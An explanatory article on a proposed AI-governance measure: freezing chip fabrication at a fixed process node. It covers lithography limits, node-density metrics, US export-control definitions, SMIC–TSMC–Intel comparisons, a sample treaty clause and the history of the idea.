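# Freezing chip fabrication at a fixed process node: factory limits, export controls and inspections as AI governance

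## How advanced chips are made and what a process node is

A node freeze would forbid chip factories to develop or produce chips beyond a set generation of manufacturing technology. Its proponents want to use it to slow the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running large AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and each new manufacturing generation provides more computing per watt and per wafer of silicon. Only a few factories in the world can produce the newest generations. Proponents argue that if those factories could not move beyond their current generation, computing power for AI would grow more slowly. No government has imposed such a rule on the whole industry. The closest existing measures are export controls that keep the best chipmaking machines out of China and conditions that governments have attached to particular factories.

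Engineers call a chip factory a fab, and a generation of its manufacturing technology a process node. Firms sell nodes under names such as "7 nm" or "N3". Nothing on a "3 nm" chip repeats every 3 nm, so anyone writing a rule about nodes has to know what the fab is doing rather than rely on the name.

### From bare wafer to AI chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across, and builds circuits on it one layer at a time. Each patterned layer goes through a similar cycle. A deposition machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or other material over the whole wafer. The wafer then gets a coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive lacquer, and goes to the lithography machine. *Lithography principles*, by ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates the lithography business, explains that this machine is essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries the layer's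 pattern, shrinks the image and focuses it on the resist, then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A developer fluid washes away the resist that the light has altered, and an etching machine removes the film wherever resist no longer protects it. Measuring tools check the width of the lines and the overlay, which is how accurately the new layer sits on the one below. The cycle then repeats for the next layer.

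A leading-edge chip needs dozens of these patterned layers. The first layers form the transistors, and the rest form the wiring. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a recent Huawei phone processor for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found fourteen levels of wiring above the transistors, with the finest at the bottom and the coarsest at the top. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through the whole process, so a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month has about 90,000 unfinished ones inside it at any moment.

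After the wafer is tested, a saw cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of circuitry, and packaging begins. Packaging is cheap finishing work for an ordinary chip, but for an AI chip it is nearly as hard as fabrication, because the processor needs data faster than memory elsewhere on the circuit board can deliver it. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, joins the processor and HBM in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, counts processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production. It estimates that packaging and memory limited output more than processor dies did in 2025.

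Rubin, the current AI processor from the American chip designer NVIDIA, is an example of the finished product. It has two processor dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, or around 800 mm² according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Together, the two dies contain 336 billion transistors. Rubin also has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, in stacks twelve dies high.

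### How fine a line light can print

Lithography sets the scale of everything else, and one formula governs it:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, covering one line and one gap. Half-pitch is half that distance. ASML calls the formula the Rayleigh criterion and writes "critical dimension" on the left-hand side. Benschop used half-pitch instead when he presented the company's roadmap in 2010, and that form is easier to compare with measurements of real chips.

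The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the illumination, the resist and the mask design. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. A row of fine lines on the mask splits the light into several beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams to form an image of the lines on the wafer. If the light arrives at an angle, so that the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, the finest pitch that can be printed is the wavelength divided by twice the NA. Half that pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / NA, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.25.

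Engineers work hard to get close to this floor. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an illuminator with 4,000 separately steerable mirrors that shape the light to suit the pattern. It also describes software that simulates the printing process and helps design the mask so that the right shape ends up on the wafer.

Most of the world's lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nm and immersion lithography, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer allows a higher numerical aperture (NA) than air would. The best of these machines reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. With a demanding but workable k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the finest pitch from one exposure is about 80 nm. At the theoretical minimum k1, it would be 71 nm.

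A k1 of 0.28 suits long parallel lines. Benschop's slides give values of 0.27 to 0.30 for flash memory, which consists largely of such lines, and 0.40 to 0.44 for the memory cells on logic chips (processors). Still, the industry has settled on 80 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm on three of the middle wiring levels in the Huawei chip, and they note that designers deliberately set such levels at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

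Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass and air both absorb it, so an EUV machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum. Its aperture is much smaller than a DUV machine's, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for this. *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, gives the aperture as 0.33 in the first production machines and 0.55 in the newest. With the same k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is about 11.5 nm at 0.33 and 7 nm at 0.55. *EUV Lithography*, a product page from the reseller eTesters, lists a slightly coarser 13 nm for the standard machines. One EUV exposure therefore prints lines about three times as fine as one DUV exposure.

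### Printing finer than one exposure allows

The 80 nm limit applies to a single exposure, but a fab can use several, as every leading chipmaker did before EUV was ready. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore’s Law* (Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es) describes how fabs needed several masks and numerous passes to finish one pattern because its features were much smaller than the 193 nm wavelength of the light. In the simplest version of this technique, called multi-patterning, the fab exposes and etches one set of lines, shifts the next mask by half a pitch, and exposes and etches a second set in the gaps.

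A better method for the finest regular patterns automatically aligns the second set of lines with the first. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges, and a deposition machine coats their tops and side walls with a thin film. A vertical etch then strips the film from every flat surface but leaves it on the side walls, and another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each printed ridge, at half the original pitch. If the fab uses those walls as the ridges for another round, it gets four lines for every one it printed.

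Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, for example, is made by SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker, which has no EUV machines. The processor's transistors sit on fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. Ahmad and Wagner's cross-sections show the fins following a grid of about 32 nm. They infer that SMIC printed lines at a pitch of 128 nm and then halved the pitch twice, first to 64 nm and then to 32 nm. This is a reconstruction from a finished chip, but it is fairly convincing because the same grid explains the odd fin spacing in both the processor cores and a block of memory.

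Using 128 nm in the formula gives a k1 of 0.45, which is comfortable even for complicated layouts. Lithography was therefore the easy part. Deposition and etching then made the pattern finer, so the tools for those two steps matter to anyone trying to control what a fab can make.

The method adds steps, and each one is another chance for something to go wrong. Self-aligned patterning produces only regular stripes, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into useful shapes, and each mask must be aligned precisely. ASML's latest DUV machine aligns a wafer to within 1 nm, while the best one it may still sell to China aligns to within 1.6 nm, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. An error of 1.6 nm is a tenth of the width of a 16 nm line. Defects also compound with each step. If every added step ruined 1% of the dies, ten added steps would ruin almost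 10%.

TSMC's prices show some of this. *China Chips and Moore's Law*, a 2023 essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, collects the company's transistor densities and wafer prices by node. The rows below give the first version of each node down to 5 nm. The 3 nm row gives the second version, N3E, because TSMC based the rest of that family on it. The first version, N3B, had 197 million transistors per square millimetre and cost $1.44 per billion transistors. The figures for older nodes are approximate, according to the essay.

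| TSMC node | Year | Million transistors per mm² | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 52.5 | $5,992 | $1.61 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |

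The price of a transistor normally falls from one node to the next. It did not fall at 20 nm, where TSMC introduced double patterning, and it rose by a fifth at 5 nm, the first node that depended on EUV machines, which cost around $150 million each. Both times, the price fell enough at the next node to more than make up for this.

The 7 nm row matters most for a freeze. TSMC's original 7 nm process used DUV alone and was an ordinary commercial success, with the cheapest transistors the company had sold up to then. TSMC introduced EUV only in later versions of that node. No physical limit therefore stops a fab without EUV at 7 nm, but every further step needs more masks, wastes more dies and leaves less room for error. According to Stratechery, DUV alone stops being economical at 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner think DUV can reach even the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, though slowly and at a high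 price.

### What a node name means

In the industry's early decades, the name of a node roughly matched a length on the chip, such as the half-pitch of the wiring or the length of a transistor's gate. Each generation multiplied the number by about 0.7, because shrinking both sides of a square to 0.7 of their length halves its area and so doubles the number of transistors that fit. Later, the features stopped shrinking at the same rate. Manufacturers changed the shape of the transistor and rearranged the layout, but kept multiplying the number in the name by 0.7.

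The name of a process node is a commercial label. Intel's "22 nm" process had a gate pitch of 90 nm, according to *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* (Gao, Yockey and Chertouh, 2025), and processes with the same number at different firms do not share the same dimensions. The labels identify generations, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If the names were lengths, going from 28 nm to 5 nm would have multiplied transistor density by about 31, but by Stratechery's figures density rose only about eightfold.

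Process nodes can be compared by three measurable quantities, which their names no longer indicate. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. Metal pitch is the repeat distance of the wires, normally those on the finest level. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, which engineers compute from standard circuit blocks so they can compare different firms' processes. The usual formula weights a small logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, a larger block that stores one bit, at 40%.

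TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7 nm generation, has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a standard row height of 240 nm, according to Ahmad and Wagner. The small logic gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, so it occupies 3 × 57 × 240, or about 41,000 square nanometres, which gives 97 million transistors per mm². Flip-flops are somewhat denser, which brings the weighted figure for N6 to 107.7 million.

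None of the three is reliable on its own. SMIC's latest process has a finer lowest-level metal pitch than Intel's newest chips, yet a much lower density. Density leaves out the memory built into a processor, whose cells have hardly shrunk in TSMC's recent nodes, and it doesn't measure speed or power consumption. It is still a good rough guide to a chip's generation. For example, Rubin has 336 billion transistors on about 1,600 mm², or 210 million per mm², close to the 215.6 million that Stratechery lists for N3E.

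One generation can also include several node names. TSMC counts its "4 nm" variants as part of the 5 nm generation, including the one used for Blackwell, the NVIDIA processor that preceded Rubin, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports.

### Who can perform the narrow steps

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that very few firms can perform, so whoever controls those firms controls the product. Advanced chipmaking has several. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and it gets their optics from Carl Zeiss SMT in Oberkochen, Germany. Nikon of Japan builds 193 nm machines with its own lenses, so Gao and colleagues overstate Zeiss's position when they call it the only firm able to make lenses for such machines. More firms supply tools for deposition, etching and measurement, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA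 in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Three companies make advanced logic chips with EUV in volume: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Epoch AI models TSMC's share of the world's wafer capacity at 5 nm and below as between 85% and 95%. For the last quarter of 2025, it estimates world output at about 445,000 wafers of the 3 nm generation and 640,000 of the 5 nm generation. The cost of keeping up explains part of the concentration. Nordqvist reports that TSMC spent $40.6 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026.

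HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and CoWoS packaging comes from TSMC. People who want to control AI through its hardware consider it important that there are so few suppliers. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book that calls for a halt to advanced AI, has published a draft treaty whose notes argue that so few facilities would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

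### The nodes behind the AI chips of late 2026

The same notes give TSMC's 5 nm process as the source of most AI chips, which was right for 2025. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 in the 5 nm family. Only AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 had moved to 3 nm.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, every main family of AI processors is moving to TSMC's 3 nm generation in 2026, including Rubin, TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD has already gone one node further with the MI455X, which it showed in July. The chip combines 2 nm computing dies with 3 nm dies for cache and input/output, as Leikeji reports. OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom have planned accelerators on both 3 nm and 2 nm, with the first deployment due in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May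 2026)*.

TSMC's accounts show the same shift. In the third quarter of 2025, the 3 nm generation brought in 23% of the company's wafer revenue, according to TSMC (2025). A year later it brought in 33%, compared with 28% for 5 nm, 10% for 7 nm and 8% for 2 nm, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Revenue share slightly overstates 3 nm's share of wafers relative to 5 nm, because 3 nm wafers cost more. At the prices implied by Epoch AI's data for late 2025, about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, the 33% and 28% shares represent nearly equal numbers of wafers.

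Phones also use these nodes, though less and less. AI chips account for just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026, and The Decoder reports a projection of 86% for 2027. The millions of 5 nm-class processors already in data centres will keep running for years, so the 5 nm generation still matters to the stock of computing power even as its share of new production falls.

According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), Rubin's successor will stay on a 3 nm process in 2027. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that TSMC has decided to build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production starting in the first half of 2028. TSMC's next node after 2 nm is A16, which TrendForce expected to be ready for production in the second half of 2026, with Apple and NVIDIA among the first customers.

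## What a freeze would forbid and how to word it

A node freeze drafted at the end of 2026 would have to address TSMC's 2 nm chips, which are already on sale. The freeze could set a common ceiling for all fabs, which would let SMIC keep improving until it caught up with TSMC. Or it could be a standstill, which would limit each firm to the processes it already uses when the rule takes effect. A standstill is simpler to check, because any new process is a violation, but it would preserve TSMC's lead over SMIC for as long as it lasted.

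### Four places to stop a new process

A freeze could forbid any of the four stages of bringing a new process into production. The first is research, in which engineers work out new transistor shapes, materials and layouts, much of it in simulation. The fab then buys tools that can make them. Next it runs pilot lots, small batches of wafers that show which steps fail and how many dies work. The last stage is volume production.

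If a rule forbade only volume production, a fab could still have a tested process and the tools to run it, so it could break the rule and have chips a few months later. Forbidding pilot runs too would mostly prevent this, because a fab can't learn to make working dies without processing wafers. A ban on buying finer tools would apply even earlier, and would cover large, expensive machines from a handful of suppliers, but it would not limit what a fab can do with the machines it already has.

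Research is the hardest activity to forbid. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It puts advances in making AI-relevant chips on a list of restricted research, along with the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would class each activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or banned, and could later move the line between the two. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. These restrictions would cover a lot of ordinary engineering. For example, Ahmad and Wagner mention a wiring layout that can cut chip area by up to 14%, which the Belgian research institute imec was due to present at a 2026 conference. A factory inspector would never come across such a layout, because it is a matter of geometry.

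### Rules that resemble a freeze

A freeze does not limit quantity, so TSMC could still build its new 3 nm fab in Tainan and as many more as it could pay for. A capacity cap limits the number of wafers or chips regardless of node, so a fab could use its whole allowance on the finest process available. A limit on training compute restricts how many calculations AI developers may use to train a model and does not apply to chipmakers. Export controls bind only one side, so Intel and TSMC can still move to the next node.

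A ban on making AI chips needs a definition of an AI chip, and American export law has one based on performance. It scores a chip by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. A chip is controlled if it scores at least 4,800, which is equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A smaller chip that scores at least 1,600 is also controlled if its performance per square millimetre is high enough.

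Regulators found this hard to apply at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained why in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A contract chipmaker may have no right to open its customer's design file, and the file does not readily show how fast the chip will be. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company join it to others in one package. BIS therefore used the node and the number of transistors, which the chipmaker can check. A chipmaker exporting a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer must now presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip. It can rebut the presumption with performance figures from a designer that meets the government's conditions, or with proof that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion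 transistors.

BIS has kept adjusting this scheme. In April 2026, it moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to the end of the year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November narrows the ways to rebut the presumption for chips from other designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

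The argument for defining the limit by node is that a chipmaker always knows which process it is running. This argument is weaker for a freeze than for an export control. Under a freeze, the chipmaker is the party that might cheat, so its knowledge is of little use unless outsiders can measure the same thing.

### The American definition of an advanced chip

Export law also has a definition of chips that are advanced because of how they are made, whatever they are for. The January 2025 rule defines an "advanced-node integrated circuit" as any of the following:

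- a logic chip with non-planar transistors, or with a production node of 16/14 nm or less;
- a NAND flash memory chip with 128 layers or more;
- a DRAM chip with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², or more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

A planar transistor lies flat in the surface of the silicon. Non-planar types include the fin transistors described earlier and the newer gate-all-around transistor, whose gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. NAND is the memory in solid-state drives, and DRAM is the working memory used to make HBM. Through-silicon vias are vertical wires that run through a die and connect it to the dies above and below.

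BIS ties its definition of "16/14 nm" to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, so a firm cannot escape the definition by renaming its process. Regulations for the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme for fabs, also use a physical measurement to define "legacy" chips. For a fab, the regulations published in the eCFR define a legacy logic chip as one of the 28 nm generation or older, meaning a planar transistor with a gate at least 28 nm long. A planar 20 nm chip falls between the two definitions and is neither advanced nor legacy.

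The numbers for logic and NAND were already in the first version, in October 2022. The DRAM test has changed repeatedly since then:

| Date | DRAM chips that count as advanced |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| October 2023 | The same, with half-pitch as given in the industry roadmap |
| December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 µm², or density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
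| January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², or density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

The December 2024 change was a mistake that anyone wording a freeze could easily repeat. To replace a node name with measurable quantities, BIS used figures from the roadmap's entry for 18 nm. The roadmap gives a cell area of 0.00194 µm², which is the textbook size of a DRAM cell (six times the square of 18 nm), but real cells are bigger. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki gives measurements of a chip from CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, whose newest generation had a nominal feature size of 16 nm. The wires that select a cell repeat every 41.7 nm in one direction and every 47.9 nm in the other, so a cell takes up about 0.0020 µm². The chip stores 0.239 gigabits per mm².

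Both figures fall just outside the December limits, so China's best memory chip did not count as "advanced", although its feature size was below the 18 nm threshold that had been in the definition from the start. Exporters had to comply with these limits from 31 December (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), and stricter ones had replaced them by the end of January. The January limit of 0.0026 µm² also covers CXMT's previous generation, sold as 18 nm, which had cells about a quarter larger, at roughly 0.0025 µm².

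The limits also had to account for HBM. Monroy, Cook and colleagues, in *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, match the December limits with HBM3 and the January limits with the older HBM2, apparently meaning that these were the best HBM dies a fab could make without meeting the corresponding definition. Cell area and density cannot distinguish HBM2 from ordinary memory of the same age, so BIS added a count of vias, because HBM needs thousands of them to connect the dies in a stack.

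The definition would be far too strict for a worldwide freeze. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) justifies the controls by the danger of America's military adversaries having advanced chips, and BIS set the thresholds well behind the leading edge. TSMC has made 16 nm chips since 2015. *Fab Tracker October 2025* (2025) lists the main manufacturers' NAND in volume production at between 218 and 321 layers, including 232 at China's YMTC. A freeze at these thresholds would close most of the advanced chip industry, so the form of the definition is more useful than its numbers.

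### N+3 against N6 and 18A

The possible measures of a process node can rank the same processes very differently. Ahmad and Wagner measured a minimum metal pitch, the distance at which the finest wires repeat, of 32.5 nm on SMIC's N+3, the process used to make Huawei's Kirin 9030. The chips Intel ships in 18A, its newest process, have a pitch of 36 nm, so SMIC is ahead of Intel by this measure.

In density, however, N+3 is only 5% ahead of N6. The two processes share a gate pitch of 57 nm, so their standard cells, the small circuit blocks that make up logic, are equally wide. The cells are 228 nm high on N+3 and 240 nm high on N6, so the small logic gate that occupies about 41,000 square nanometres on N6 needs only 3 × 57 × 228, or about 39,000, on N+3. Multiplying N6's overall density of 107.7 million transistors per mm² by the ratio of the heights, 240/228 or 1.053, gives 113.4 million,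 the figure that Ahmad and Wagner report for N+3. They also put N+3 at 38% below the densest version of Intel's 18A, which implies about 183 million for that version.

That calculation does not include metal pitch. The 32.5 nm wires are short connections inside a cell, and SMIC fits five of them between the power lines where TSMC fits four. Five wires at 32.5 nm take up 162.5 nm, and four at 40 nm take up 160 nm. SMIC used the finer pitch to fit an extra wire into about the same space, which makes cells easier to lay out but hardly any smaller. Intel moved the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room at the front. 18A can go down to 32 nm, but Intel used a wider pitch for its Panther Lake processors, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* explains.

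If a freeze is meant to hold the industry at TSMC's 7 nm generation, a good metric should allow N6 and N+3 but exclude 18A. N6 belongs to that generation, N+3 matches it in density, and 18A is well past it.

| Yardstick and limit | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's name: no number below 7 nm | Fails | Has no size in its name | Fails (18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm) |
| Finest metal pitch: at least 36 nm | Passes (about 40) | Fails (32.5) | Passes as shipped (36), fails at its minimum (32) |
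| Density: at most 120 million per mm² | Passes (107.7) | Passes (113.4) | Fails (about 183) |
| Architecture: no gate-all-around | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Architecture: no non-planar transistors | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tools: no EUV | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The maker's name for a process is useless for defining the limit. Metal pitch ranks the processes in almost the reverse of their true order, and under a metal-pitch limit Intel's 18A could be legal in one product and illegal in another. Gate pitch does not distinguish N+3 from N6, and it cannot shrink much further, since Ahmad and Wagner put the practical limit at 48 nm even with EUV. That is only a sixth smaller than in the 7 nm generation, so a limit based on gate pitch will always produce borderline cases.

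A density limit works best, provided it leaves some margin. A limit of 110 million transistors per square millimetre would have banned N+3 and allowed N6 because of a 12 nm difference in cell height. Measurements are not accurate enough to support such a fine distinction. Ahmad and Wagner measured the pitch of one of N6's wiring layers at about 43 nm when it is really about 40, probably because the wires in their sample were sparse. The rule also has to specify which cells it covers. TSMC offers both a dense set and a faster, larger set for N6, and a firm could submit whichever suited it. The rule should cover the densest set a fab can make, though cutting open a chip that doesn't use that set may not be enough to show that it exists.

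Defining a freeze by transistor architecture has an advantage, because a fab cannot disguise which type it makes. Fins and gate-all-around transistors look different under an electron microscope, and no choice of layout turns one into the other. The US already controls exports of technology for making gate-all-around transistors. But a freeze that allowed only fins would still leave a lot of room to increase density. Ahmad and Wagner sketch two successors to N+3 that would use no EUV and do not depend on gate-all-around transistors. The first, with a gate pitch of 54 nm and cells 198 nm high, would reach 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. The second would move part of the wiring to the back of the wafer and reach 163.6 million.

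A tool list fails for a related reason. A ban on EUV would stop N6, which uses it for several layers, but allow N+3, which is slightly denser. The American list therefore covers more than EUV and describes machines by what they can do. One entry covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, calculated with the formula from the previous section and a k1 of 0.25. With 193 nm light, that requires a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. A lens in air cannot exceed 1, so the entry covers immersion machines but not dry ones. It applies only to machines that also align layers to within 1.5 nm, and a second entry covers those that align to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. Other entries cover upgrades, including any add-on that lets a listed machine process over 1% more wafers an hour.

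Such a list grows quickly. The December 2024 rule alone added controls on 24 new types of tools, according to Monroy and colleagues. A freeze could instead allow only named tools, which would at least require a fab to justify any new one. It would still need a density limit, because Chinese fabs achieved N+3 with machines they already had.

### Improvements that stay within a node

SMIC calls N+3 the third generation of its 7 nm process. N+3 fits the same cell into 82% of the area it took up in the previous generation, N+2, which had a gate pitch of 63 nm and cells 252 nm high. That makes N+3 about 22% denser, and a freeze "at 7 nm" would have allowed the whole gain. A limit on pitches would not have prevented TSMC from making N6 denser than its original 7 nm process, because TSMC did so by rearranging the cells without shrinking the pitches.

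Density is again the better measure, but a firm could hold it steady for years and still raise its yields or make each chip use less electricity, which is valuable in a data centre. Fabs adjust their recipes all the time to reduce defects, so a strict rule that listed every dimension of a process and banned any departure as a new process would be unpopular and nearly impossible to check. A freeze should probably tolerate improvements below the density ceiling and accept that AI chips will keep getting somewhat better.

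### Memory, packaging and phone chips

A freeze on logic chips alone would still allow high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to improve, so memory needs its own limit. The US test for DRAM is a workable model because its cell areas come from actual production and its via count identifies dies meant for stacking.

A density limit has to specify whether it applies to each die or to the whole package. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic and quotes its future densities per square millimetre of the package. On that basis, Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a current AMD AI chip, with a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm die, would reach 460 million transistors per mm². A limit per package would make it illegal to stack two dies that are each legal, while a limit per die would not restrict stacking. American law uses both approaches. Its DRAM definition divides the capacity of a whole stack by its footprint, so four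 stacked dies of 0.06 gigabits per mm² each would together count as advanced. Its definition for logic depends only on how the transistors are made.

Drafters would be tempted to exempt phone chips, which are made on the same production lines as AI chips. An exemption based on transistor count would be easy to write. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², so at 113.4 million transistors per mm² it has at most 16 billion transistors, well below the American threshold of 30 billion. NVIDIA's Rubin has eleven times the threshold.

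Exempting particular products, such as phone chips, would defeat a freeze. To make phone chips on a finer node, a fab has to do the research, install the tools and run wafers until the yield is good. Making AI chips on the same line then mostly requires a new design and a new set of masks. A freeze therefore has to cover the line whatever it produces, so phones would also stop benefiting from new nodes. This drawback is the clearest difference between a node freeze and a ban on AI chips.

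### A sample clause

The clause below sets a common ceiling at TSMC's 3 nm generation, the main source of AI chips in late 2026. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. No fab may make logic dies, in any quantity or for any purpose, by a process whose densest standard cells exceed 230 million transistors per mm², or 190 million if the transistors are gate-all-around. The count uses the standard weighting of logic gates and flip-flops, and applies to each die separately.
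2. No fab may make DRAM dies with smaller cells, or with more through-silicon vias per die, than the smallest cells and the highest via count in volume production anywhere on the date of signature.
3. No fab may acquire, install or upgrade a tool on the annexed list, except to replace one of the same model.
4. Processing a test wafer counts as making a die. Simulation and design studies remain legal, but firms must report them.
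5. The inspecting body may lower the limits or extend the list of tools. Raising a limit requires the consent of every party.

The freeze has two density limits for logic because of Intel's 18A process. TSMC's N3E has 215.6 million transistors per mm², so a limit of 230 million leaves a margin of 7%. Subtracting N3E's density from the stacked AMD chip's 460 million gives about 245 million for TSMC's 2 nm process, which is too close to 230 million to rule that process out reliably. Banning gate-all-around transistors, which the 2 nm process uses, would rule it out but would also shut down 18A, which is less dense than N3E and already on the market. A separate limit of 190 million for gate-all-around transistors allows 18A, at 183 million, and rules out 2 nm by a wide margin.

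The clause would force TSMC to shut down its 2 nm lines, which so far bring in only a small part of its revenue. Setting the ceiling at 2 nm would avoid the shutdown but allow chips one generation more advanced. The third paragraph is also less even-handed than it looks. SMIC would have the right to go from 113 million transistors per mm² to 230 million, but if the annex included EUV machines, it could not buy the equipment it would need to do so. Leaving EUV machines out of the annex would let Chinese fabs catch up under the freeze.

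The density count leaves out the memory built into processors, so a fab could keep shrinking it. SMIC's memory cells shrank by about 19% between N+2 and N+3. A fab could also keep a denser set of logic cells in reserve and show inspectors only chips that used a less dense set. A firm that reached the limit would still be allowed to stack its dies, raise its yields and build more fabs.

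## The case for stopping at the factory, and who proposes it

The idea of restraining computing at the chip factory predates the AI chips it now targets. In 2012, the essayist Gwern Branwen asked in *Slowing Moore's Law* whether governments could regulate chip factories to stop processors from improving. Moore's law is the trend for each generation of chips to hold more transistors and so provide more computing for the money. Gwern did not argue that anyone should end it, and wrote that doing so would take a very solid case.

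### Brain emulation and the bow tie

Gwern was concerned about whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. Estimates of the computing required ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, so emulation seemed to depend on hardware. AI written from scratch seemed to depend more on clever algorithms and might need far less computing. A chip slowdown would therefore make AI more likely to arrive before emulation. But deep learning, the method behind today's AI, turned out to need enormous amounts of computing. Today's proponents therefore want a chip slowdown in order to slow AI, whereas Gwern expected one to favour AI over emulation.

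Gwern pictured the chip industry as a bow tie, with the many skills, materials and machines that go into a fab on one side, the many products that use its chips on the other, and a small number of factories as the knot in the middle. Fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing at the time. Such a knot gives a regulator leverage over the network. In a network without one, like the physical internet, changing anything means changing a large share of the nodes.

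Ending research is the measure in the essay closest to a node freeze. Gwern reasoned that existing fabs would still cut costs somewhat, and that prices would then level off until somebody made a new discovery. Moore's law had by then held for more than 60 years, but nobody had seriously tried to stop it and governments had subsidised it for much of that time, so its long run may not mean that it is unstoppable.

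Readers who discussed the essay online mostly attacked the politics. One objected that a country that outlawed better chips would hand an advantage to every country that did not, and that governments had achieved little on carbon emissions, a similar problem. Gwern answered that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had gone much better than people once predicted, since no rogue state had built a hydrogen bomb and no country had improved on the best American and Russian designs. Gwern argued that stopping Moore's law should be easier, because a country continuing it alone would have to make comparable improvements again and again without foreign suppliers.

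The critic replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty put no controls on the five countries that were already making nuclear weapons, so it protected their monopoly and gave them good reason to enforce it. A chip freeze, by contrast, would bind the countries that make the best chips, and would also hurt countries that only buy computers. The critic thought the big manufacturers would never agree, and that China would carry on by itself if they did. Gwern asked how many decades China would need to catch up without foreign tools.

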